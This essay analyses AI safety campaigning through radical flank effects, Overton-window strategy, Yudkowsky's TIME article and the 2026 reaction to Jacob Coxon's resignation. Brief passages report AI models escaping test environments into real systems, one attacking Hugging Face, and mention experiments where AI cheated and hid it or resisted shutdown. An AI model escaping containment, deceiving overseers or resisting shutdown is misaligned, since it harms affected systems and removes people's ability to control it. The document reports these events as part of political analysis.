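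A few people go further. Members of Stop AI, a smaller group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, which makes them the closest AI equivalent to the road blockers in the climate studies. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, who is 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in the same city. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, remarks on the gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. A hunger strike is drastic, but it endangers the striker and hardly inconveniences anyone else. The experiments covered protests that disrupt or harm other people, so we can't tell from them whether a hunger strike would make moderates look better.

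Someone who defends absolutist messaging by citing the radical flank effect is relying on research about a different kind of radical. That research also gives AI campaigners no reason to start throwing stones. Violence is wrong, the experiments that found a benefit to moderates found only a small one, and the French experiment found damage to the policies themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that safety groups condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home.

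The moderates are hard to identify. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris counts MIRI and PauseAI as radicals and himself as a moderate. But the moderates he describes mostly lobby AI companies and seldom campaign for laws, so more public support would help them little. He also says he is excited about many radical projects and might work on one someday, so the two sides are partly dividing up the work.

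The public may not see a ban on superintelligence as radical. In the animal rights experiment, people rated their support for the group that wanted to end meat eating at an average of 2.5 out of seven. A superintelligence ban is much more popular, since 64% of Americans backed a conditional one in the poll released with the Future of Life Institute's statement. Moderates can't gain much from being compared with a demand that most voters already like. They might gain more among officials, many of whom would regard the same demand as outlandish.

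### One movement or several

Radical groups can make moderate ones look better by contrast only if people can tell them apart. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a small survey in which 83% of 250 people had heard of the British group Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Most of the public has probably never heard of MIRI, let alone a moderate policy group. Suppose 5% of voters know of both, and the contrast raises their support for the moderates by 4 points out of 100, as in the climate experiment. Average support among all voters would then rise by 0.2 points, which is too little for a poll to detect.

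A congressional aide, by contrast, may meet someone from MIRI on Monday and someone who wants incident reporting on Thursday, which is much closer to reading two descriptions in a row. If the flank effect matters for AI, it probably matters most in offices like hers.

Radical and moderate groups are not always easy to tell apart. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI and ControlAI as endorsers alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for Humane Technology. The Seismic Foundation also endorsed it, although Trippenbach and Scala, who work there, think extinction is a poor message. The London march included both people who fear extinction and illustrators who object to AI companies using their work. Such coalitions are a sensible way to gain numbers, but moderates lose some of the benefit of contrast with radicals because onlookers see a single group.

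Other observers think there is hardly a movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a local data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill would probably not think of herself as a moderate in the same movement as Yudkowsky. If the public also sees these as separate causes, MIRI can't help or harm most of them.

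Opponents have an interest in linking moderates to radicals. Berglund and colleagues found that a Conservative minister in Britain called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. Labour wanted to ban new oil and gas licences, but it was not a radical flank organisation. Simpson and colleagues expect attempts like this to weaken, and perhaps reverse, the positive effect that radicals can have for moderates. They expect the effect to be stronger when moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

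Distancing themselves from radicals is riskier for AI moderates than for climate moderates. Friends of the Earth could disown Just Stop Oil without casting doubt on climate change, which 82% of people in another of Berglund and colleagues' surveys called an important issue. An AI moderate who tells a senator to ignore the people predicting extinction may lead him to think the whole danger is imaginary, including the part she wants him to regulate. She would do better to say that she shares MIRI's worry but thinks extinction is less likely and supports a different bill. That would distinguish her demands from MIRI's without attacking the premise they share.

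The same shared premise makes association more dangerous. If MIRI discredits the idea that AI could kill people on a huge scale, moderates lose their best reason for asking for strict rules, whereas climate scientists still have their measurements if a campaigner discredits road blockades. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all, and Transformer quotes his fear that "reductive overtones" would capture it and muddy the policy debate. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

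PauseAI's reply is that radicals can help moderates by recruiting voters who care about extinction, even if nobody finds the moderates more reasonable by comparison. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, PauseAI recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its volunteers but said that acting was impossible without public support. On this view, policy experts can write excellent proposals, but politicians face no group of voters who care about extinction. Three hundred marchers are a very small start on such a group, though more than PauseAI had the year before.

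### When moderates make recklessness look responsible

Simon Lermen argues in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* that a gain for moderates, treated so far as a good thing, can be a disaster. If radicals can make moderates look reasonable, he says, then moderates can make a sensible position look radical just by offering a middle position.

He imagines explorers in a cave that is starting to collapse. Some want to press on to the treasure and others want to leave at once. Then a third group proposes carrying on with helmets and other basic precautions, and asks everyone not to be distracted by the "cave doomers". Leaving, which had been one of two options, now looks extreme. When a big rock falls, it might have persuaded everyone to leave, but instead the moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to put on helmets.

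Dasch and colleagues' American experiment offers some support for this. The violent group got less support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one, so moderates can take support away from radicals. Again, the radicals were violent, and readers may be more forgiving of nonviolent ones.

The story makes the moderates look foolish because the reader knows that helmets are useless against a collapsing cave. With AI, that is exactly what people disagree about. Suppose that without moderates there is a 10% chance of a halt, which removes the danger, and a 90% chance that companies carry on regardless, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is 45%. Now suppose that moderates cut the chance of a halt to 5% but create a 60% chance of incremental regulation, which leaves a 35% chance of carrying on regardless. If the regulation reduces the danger from 50% to 40%, the overall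 risk falls to 41.5% and the moderates have done some good. If it reduces the danger only to 48%, the overall risk rises to about 46%, and everyone would have been safer if the moderates had stayed at home. (All of these numbers are invented.)

People who side with Lermen tend to think the second case is closer to the truth, and to see the moderates as having a different goal, not a gentler version of the same one. One participant in the discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* insists that the two camps are "trying to do very different things" and that one of those things will kill everyone. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complains more mildly that sophisticated people worry far too much about regulating AI in slightly the wrong way, when regulating it too little would do so much more harm.

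A positive radical flank effect would be a mixed blessing for Yudkowsky and Soares, who have little faith in anything short of a ban. If their book frightened Congress into requiring safety reports and Congress then considered the matter closed, they would not count the book as a success, though a moderate would.

Moderates can avoid some of this by choosing carefully what to ask for. A law that certifies a model as safe after a few tests gives the developer a reason to carry on. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked instead for the tools to slow development down later. That request is modest enough for a cautious politician to support, and granting it would make a halt easier to carry out.

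## How radical demands change what politicians will discuss

MIRI hopes to shatter the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can safely support. If it succeeded, a senator could call for a halt to superintelligence development and his colleagues would debate the proposal instead of laughing at it. Many campaigners assume that extreme demands widen the window, but that isn't what Joseph Overton had in mind when he came up with the concept.

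### Overton's sliding window

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to explain to donors why they should fund a group that has no vote in the legislature. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes how his colleague Joseph Lehman demonstrated the answer with a legal pad numbered from 0 to 100 and a sliding plastic window that showed only 30 to 60. If the numbers are tax rates, a politician who wants to keep his seat can propose 30%, but he can't propose 20% until someone slides the window to include it.

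Lehman (2009) stresses that politicians seldom move the Overton window and usually follow changes in public attitudes. The Mackinac Center's *Ever wonder how politicians choose which policies they'll support?* attributes most movement of the window to the slow evolution of social values. Neither source explains how a campaigner could speed up that movement. The model describes which policies are acceptable at a given moment, and Lehman complained in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that people mistake it for a "negotiating technique".

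The Mackinac Center defines the Overton window as the policies politicians can support without expecting voters to punish them. A ban on superintelligence may already be inside it, since most Americans backed a conditional ban in 2025. Yet members of Congress who liked Soares's book would praise it only in private. They may have expected public support to vanish once opponents campaigned against a ban, or they may have worried less about voters than about looking foolish in front of colleagues, donors and journalists. Persuading more of the public would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

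### How campaigners hope to move it

The slowest method is to repeat an argument until it stops sounding strange. *The myth of the Overton Window*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring, gives the example of same-sex marriage, which was somewhere between radical and unthinkable in 1991. Writers such as Andrew Sullivan argued for it anyway, and by 2003 many people were happy to endorse it, although it still couldn't win elections. This is what Overton had in mind, because Sullivan wanted the policy he asked for and tried to persuade people it was good. MIRI is arguing for a halt in the same way. But same-sex marriage didn't become legal across the United States until 2015, and Soares thinks humanity probably doesn't have another decade.

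A quicker method relies on contrast. The television presenter Rachel Maddow explained the Overton window by saying that after someone floats a "super nuts" idea, slightly less nuts ones start to seem acceptable. Yglesias calls this the mutant version of Overton's theory. He accepts that it sometimes works, since Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer health care made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan look moderate. But he thinks Sanders helped because single-payer is a sensible policy that Canada and Denmark already have. He argues that activists who wanted to abolish the police turned police reform into a subject that Democratic leaders avoid.

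Yglesias mostly objects to people who make extreme demands they don't believe in. That objection doesn't apply to MIRI, which does want a halt, but his point about backlash still applies. He also distinguishes the contrast effect from ordinary bargaining, in which a legislator introduces a strong bill and gives parts of it away. Bargaining works only if the other side accepts the basic case, because nobody negotiates with people whose ideas seem senseless. So demanding a halt could be a useful opening bid with a senator who already thinks AI is dangerous, but probably not with one who doesn't.

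Campaigners can also try to make other people feel free to speak, as the Center for AI Safety tried to do for researchers with its 2023 statement. If members of Congress keep quiet out of embarrassment, a few respected colleagues who speak openly might help them more than another favourable poll. An absolutist campaigner can start this by persuading the first of those colleagues, but he can also make it harder for members to speak openly if agreeing with him is embarrassing.

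### Levin's case for small wins

In 2024 Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued that AI safety campaigners rely too heavily on the metaphor of the Overton window. He said it makes them forget that a radical demand can backfire, because people rarely close a window by accident when trying to open it. He preferred the metaphor of "poisoning the well". Policymakers have little time and judge proposals partly by whether they seem credible and widely supported. If they associate a group with one outlandish idea, they may dismiss its sensible ideas too.

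Levin thought the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and bring their ideal policy closer. One of his examples was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everyone and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. His AI example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave officials the legal authority to collect information about the most advanced models. He expected that a later government could expand this authority instead of having to create it. He also expected officials to gain experience and people to come to see it as normal for the government to have this information.

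Levin called this a ratchet because he expected such progress to be hard to reverse, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A president can revoke an order much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so progress made through legislation may still be hard to reverse. But small wins are often small because they avoid Congress, which also makes them the easiest to undo.

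A self-described longtime Washington insider replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that those tend to be either sweeping, such as Obamacare, or huge packages needed to keep the government working. They concluded that the system favours big requests. But legislators attach many small proposals to those packages, which partly supports Levin.

One commenter had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what made meetings annoying or a waste of time. None mentioned radical ideas, and many were curious about the more speculative dangers. The nearest complaint was about visitors who don't understand why something can't happen, for instance because it needs approval from a particular committee. The commenter concluded that people who are uninformed, waste time, explain things badly or have no concrete request make policymakers less receptive to others.

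This is better evidence than most people in the debate have, but it's informal. If one in ten policymakers would have complained about radical ideas, the chance of hearing no such complaint would be about 12% in 20 conversations and 1.5% in 40. So the complaint is probably uncommon, at least among people willing to talk to an AI safety campaigner. Policymakers who think the subject is absurd may have declined to meet, and a polite official might describe a radical visitor as "uninformed" rather than "radical".

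Levin answered that radicalism and incompetence are connected. The less familiar a proposal is, the better its supporters have to explain it, and radical proposals usually involve more complicated procedures. Creating an agency to license the training of AI models, for example, is much harder than amending an export control law, which is fairly simple. A campaigner who wants an international treaty therefore has many more chances to look ignorant than one who wants a new reporting form.

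Levin also conceded that his strategy depends on having time. If there is no time to build on small wins, he would take a 2% chance of getting the policy that works. But even if only five years remained, he thought campaigners would be better placed in 2029 if they had won something in 2024 and 2026. MIRI's supporters could accept this and still disagree about whether small wins lead towards a halt. Soares suspects that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, worked against a halt by implying that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem, which held the Overton window in place.

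### What happened after the TIME article

Levin and the commenter agreed that several warnings had helped, including the Center for AI Safety's statement and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. They disagreed about Yudkowsky's 2023 article, which the commenter counted among the strongly positive warnings. This surprised Levin, who put the article in a separate category because it asks governments to take specific, radical actions, while most of the others only describe a danger.

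Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME on 29 March 2023. He argued that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling a superhuman AI, and that if regulators held the field to the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, they would shut it down the next day. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every AI training chip (GPU) sold and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one. He also wanted them to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

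Within days, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked about the article at a White House briefing, quoting its warning that "literally everyone on earth will die". Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* records laughter at this point, and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, reported that the press secretary laughed too. Both sides can cite this episode as evidence, since nobody would have put such a question to the White House a few months earlier, but the people in the room treated it as a joke.

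One opposing piece, RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), took it more seriously. The piece, which is optimistic about AI, "saw nothing to chuckle at" and raised the concern that overly dire warnings might cause governments to halt a valuable technology. Yudkowsky told TIME that when he began giving interviews that year, he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people had listened.

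The proposal for air strikes soon circulated apart from the rest of the plan. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, didn't mention the moratorium. Levin wrote in 2024 that he regularly heard "bombing datacenters" cited as an example of a clearly extreme policy. Occasionally it seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable. At other times people used it as proof that doomers want crazy things and should be ignored, and often as a sign that they don't understand politics. The phrase omits the treaty that the strikes would enforce, which makes it sound like vigilantism. The principle is less unusual than the phrase suggests, because governments already use force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as the United States did when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

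A reader who discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong attributed the split to different estimates of the risk. If the risk is about 1%, they wrote, nearly everyone would agree that the proposals are deranged, while at 50% or more everyone would want to destroy the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcing the moratorium would halve the risk of extinction but add a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills four billion people. The added risk of war amounts to 200 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% would expect the reduction in that risk to save only 40 million lives, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect it to save two billion.

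Most readers therefore encountered the article's policy conclusion before they had accepted its premise. A reader who puts the risk at 1% and sees a man calmly recommend air strikes learns that he is extremely worried, and may wonder whether he knows something she doesn't. She may also decide that his judgement is terrible and become less willing to believe him about the risk, which is more likely if she has never heard of him.

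### What McKibben's campaign changed

One of the few attempts to measure this sort of influence comes from climate politics. In 2012 the activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", and his group 350.org began campaigning for universities to sell their fossil fuel shares. Most climate campaigners at the time wanted limits on carbon and didn't treat any one industry as an enemy.

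Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman examined about 42,000 articles on climate change, published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they used software to map the network of people and issues in the coverage and tracked a score for how central each one was. An issue scores highly if it is closely linked to other high-scoring issues. The scores of liberal issues, such as a carbon tax and severe weather, rose by 97% on average, and the carbon tax's score rose by 134%.

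Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, quotes Schifeling and Hoffman's account of how the debate shifted. Before the second half of 2012, conservative and liberal issues were about equally central to the debate, and the radicals were marginal. Going into 2013, the radicals and the liberal issues rose together and came to dominate. Both declined from late 2014 but stayed above their starting point. Schifeling and Hoffman conclude that McKibben's campaign drew attention to milder policies that had previously been marginal.

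The increase is large, but the study can't establish that McKibben caused it. Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, which would have pushed severe weather into the news even without the student campaign. In June 2013, President Obama announced a plan to cut carbon pollution, another of the liberal issues. Congress never passed a carbon tax, and centrality doesn't measure approval, since an article attacking the tax can make it more central.

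In 2021, researchers tested whether messages about divestment affect voters, using four survey experiments with 3,945 people in the United States, India and South Africa. Some participants read a mock news article about organisations selling their fossil fuel shares, and in one of the American experiments others watched a video by 350.org. Participants generally believed that divestment was becoming more common, but their support for climate policies hardly changed. Investors may have been easier to influence. Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) found that divestment pledges that went viral lowered the share prices of companies with high carbon emissions.

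In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, Schifeling and Hoffman describe how the idea of divestment spread by turning into talk of "stranded assets", meaning coal and oil reserves that companies may never be able to sell. Business newspapers and even the governor of the Bank of England could discuss these as a financial risk without calling anyone a public enemy. Naomi Klein's 2014 book attacking capitalism had much less influence on the debate, and Schifeling and Hoffman suspect this was because nobody could translate its argument in the same way. The comparison is slightly unfair to Klein, because her book came out when most of the study period was over and had no comparable student campaign behind it.

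Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's programme are fairly easy to put in terms a budget committee would use, though "everyone dies" is harder. Some members of Congress now support tracking AI chips because they want to stop smuggling to China. A senator can vote for tracking without believing in extinction, and it would make a halt easier to enforce.

Institutions can also weaken a demand by translating it into something milder. In *Framing divestment*, Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,474 news articles and found that universities answered students' calls for divestment with alternative narratives. A university might offer responsible investment or a carbon-neutral portfolio while keeping its oil shares. AI companies could similarly respond to calls for a halt by publishing a safety policy while continuing to train larger models.

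### What a study of the AI debate would need

A researcher could repeat Schifeling and Hoffman's analysis with articles about AI, starting before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The study would also need hearing transcripts, speeches and bills, because the Overton window concerns politicians. For each passage, the researcher would record who was speaking, what policy they mentioned and whether they endorsed, rejected or mocked it. Otherwise, the study would count jokes about bombing data centres as evidence that Yudkowsky's messaging had succeeded.

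The hardest part would be separating the campaigners' influence from that of other events. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause eight days later, and Yudkowsky's article followed a week after that. If politicians talked more about AI in April, the dates alone can't show which of these caused it. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 raises the same problem, because it came amid rapid improvements in AI.

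An experiment would avoid this problem. Campaigners who plan to brief every member of Congress could randomly choose which half to visit first, then count how many in each half mention superintelligence in public over the following months. If 10% of the unvisited members and 20% of the visited ones did so, a comparison of all 535 would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Members talk to each other, which would make the difference harder to detect. But the campaigners would lose very little by randomizing the order, since they couldn't visit everyone at once anyway.

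### Whether better AI moved the window

Many people think the campaigners deserve little credit. One commenter on Soares's post about courage argued that the Overton window in Washington, the range of ideas politicians will discuss, had shifted almost entirely because AI systems got better. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion. Effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, had worded their public warnings carefully for years to avoid sounding alarmist. Then the public became intensely interested in AI almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without any of this preparation.

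Soares accepts part of the explanation. He noticed a marked change in conversations after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025. But he says elected officials had already been surprisingly receptive, and that congressional staff's response to him in the summer of 2023 was a big part of why he suggested writing the book. He also credits people who spent years showing politicians arguments and demonstrations, and thinks those who were blunt achieved more. Stories about AI that cheats and hides it, or that resists being switched off in experiments, seemed to him to matter at least as much as new capabilities.

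His dates don't rule out the rival explanation, because by the summer of 2023 congressional staff had been able to use ChatGPT for more than six months. But a politician could use a chatbot and think only about jobs, cheating in schools or competition with China, not extinction. Better AI probably made politicians willing to listen, and campaigners may account for some of what they heard. Researchers could test this by comparing countries whose politicians saw the same AI systems but had very different amounts of contact with campaigners.

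The essayist doubts that anyone can plan such shifts. A campaigner would have to predict how journalists, allies and opponents will react to her words and then to each other. People remember the few strategies that seemed to work and forget the many that didn't. The essayist admits that this account of effective altruism is also a tidy story told afterwards, and that building credibility during the quiet years seems to have helped.

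If politicians start to listen mainly because of new AI systems or accidents, campaigners can't choose when that happens, but they can decide what they will have said publicly by then. When AI risk began to get more attention in 2023, many effective altruists had said less in public than they believed in private. MIRI avoids that problem by stating its full view now, and a moderate can avoid it by publishing her estimate of 25% along with the law she would want after a disaster.

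## How the speaker and the timing affect the response

Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, reached a far larger audience than MIRI with a milder message, although MIRI had been stating its full view for years. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years helping to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Similar warnings from other people who had quit AI companies got a few million views at most, so the comparison gives some idea of how much the response depends on the wording and how much on the speaker and the timing.

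### What Coxon said

Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". His warning is as severe as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but much less certain, because he wrote "could" and attributed the belief to others.

Coxon demanded almost nothing from governments. He mainly urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which is a very cautious way to ask for a halt. His post is therefore closer to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence than to the book, and it isn't absolutist extinction messaging.

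Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

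### Three resignations

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones:

| Resignation | What the speaker said | Who was supposed to act | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Nobody in particular | About 1 million in 48 hours |
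| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade | AI researchers | Over 150 million in two days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but readers could easily take Leike's complaint for an office dispute. Sharma's letter was poetic and referred to Rilke, and NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) quotes him as blaming "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Coxon told readers in plain words that AI might kill them. The greater severity of Coxon's warning may explain some of the difference in response. Greater certainty probably doesn't explain it, since Sharma said flatly that the world was in peril and had the smallest audience.

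X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen and can count the same person more than once, so 150 million views could come from far fewer people, many of whom scrolled past. But this applies to all three posts, so it can't explain why Coxon's had about 25 times as many views as Leike's.

### What politicians did

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom say much about AI.

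Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chairs the commerce committee, called the risk "scary as hell", a remark that The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* credits to Politico. He had sounded much more relaxed in 2025, when he said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American", as quoted in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

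But politicians had started work on most of the proposals before Coxon resigned. Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Sanders had been asking for a slowdown for months, as Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*.

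The same is true in Britain. Lichtenberg's list of responses includes a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" model development. If this means Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence, it was not a response to Coxon, because MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the bill the day before his post. ControlAI had drafted it. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

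Coxon's post therefore changed what politicians said that week more than what they proposed. He had asked for so little that each of them could use the warning to support something they already wanted. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, while the Republican Nathaniel Moran called for prudence and said that AI needed to flourish.

House leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. By 23 September, Republicans in Congress were dismissing the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). New York's City Council moved faster. Its speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while members considered a package of AI bills,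 according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

One senior House Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is a problem for moderates who hope that hedging will protect them, because Coxon had hedged with "could" and the lawmaker apparently overlooked it. Despite rejecting the warning, the lawmaker supported a measure it had made more likely, a new select committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

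It is harder to tell how the public responded to the post. The polls Lichtenberg cites all came before it and mostly concern data centres. In the AP-NORC survey published just before the November midterms, voters still ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The post's 150 million views weren't enough to make AI a top issue, though they may have raised its ranking from an even lower starting point.

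### Why this post spread

Seniority can't explain the response. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Coxon was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

A better explanation is that Coxon gave something up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still has equity in OpenAI. This makes it harder to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value. But Leike and Sharma had quit too, and the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the detail about the shares. His sacrifice may have helped with journalists and senators, but most people who saw the post can't have known about it. Karpf (2026),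 in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubts that it was much of a sacrifice, because he expects Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost immediately.

Hubinger's support probably mattered more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says it made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. A company can more easily dismiss a former employee as disgruntled than someone it still pays to work on the problem. However, attention may already have been surging when Hubinger replied. The Next Web dates his reply to the day after the post, and the Associated Press reported that the post had reached over 100 million people overnight.

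His 10% estimate also frightened people more than one might expect from a hedge. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for not knowing what will happen, whereas people outside take it as a safety warning. Machine learning researchers had given similar estimates in a 2022 survey, but few people outside the field had heard someone at an AI company say this so bluntly about his own employer's technology.

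Timing could explain even more. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. Someone who already blames AI companies for her electricity bill may find it easier to believe that those companies are risking her life.

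The data-centre explanation only partly fits the three resignations, though. Several pollsters and trackers date the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026. Sharma resigned on 9 February, yet he reached fewer people than Leike, who resigned when data centres were barely a public issue. Sharma may have been a few weeks too early, or his letter may have been too vague for people to connect it with their own complaints.

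AI had also become more alarming. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini thinks this gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning two days before Coxon's post. On the day of the post, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and said it was training a much more powerful model. But the AI employees' letter in July also followed the OpenAI escape, and Congress reacted far less strongly to it.

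Any of these causes could have mattered, and some may have worked only in combination. Three resignations are too few to separate them.

### Availability cascades

The post may also have spread partly by luck. Lichtenberg points to the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades. In such a cascade, someone expresses a fear and other people repeat it. Because people judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, the repetition makes the fear seem more plausible, so they repeat it again. Some who have doubts join in or keep quiet because they don't want to look callous.

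A related model shows that two matching decisions can be enough to start such a process. Suppose a hundred people decide in turn whether a warning is credible. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and each can see what the earlier people decided. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if her own impression differs, because their two impressions outweigh her one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their decisions add no information. If the first two disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two were. The group is wrong about 31% of the time. If the same hundred people voted in secret, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

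Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so we can't judge whether Coxon is right by the size of his audience or by whether the reaction was a cascade. Similarly, a senator who sees thirty colleagues express alarm may join them to avoid looking complacent. In that case, the number of senators expressing alarm is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

Luck also gives campaigners a reason to keep trying. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable departures or mass statements from AI companies since 2023. If each had a 10% chance of setting off a cascade, the chance that at least one would do so was 41%. If they were all equally well written, the wording of the successful one would not explain why it succeeded.

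### Warning about AI while building it

Coxon resolved a contradiction that troubles many insiders. If an AI company says its technology could kill everyone, the obvious question is why the company is building it. Listeners judge people's beliefs partly by their actions, so staying in the job looks like evidence that the danger isn't serious.

Hubinger can defend staying at Anthropic if his work reduces the chance of extinction by even one in a million, because that would save about 8,000 lives in expectation. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. But a stranger can't easily tell whether someone is really trapped or making excuses, especially when that person is well paid.

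Tone can raise the same doubt. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thinks Hubinger presented possible extinction like "a fun little factoid". He finds Shlegeris, by contrast, too dry. Shlegeris wrote in November that there was perhaps a 20% chance of AI misalignment making normal life impossible within a year, but surrounded the estimate with qualifications. Wennerberg says that if he believed such things, he would be out of his mind. He finds the Stop AI protesters easier to believe, although he also thinks the cause has driven them slightly mad.

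This resembles Soares's worry about speakers who sound embarrassed, except that Hubinger and Shlegeris sound calm. Soares, who has stopped saving for retirement, has less of this problem because he acts as if he means what he says. But seeming sincere isn't enough to be believed. Karpf accepts that the Anthropic researchers are sincere and still thinks they are ideologues who have talked each other into extreme beliefs, though he is willing to use their warnings as another argument against data centres. Hubinger's calm tone may have affected his credibility, but it didn't stop his post from making headlines.

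### Paid influencers

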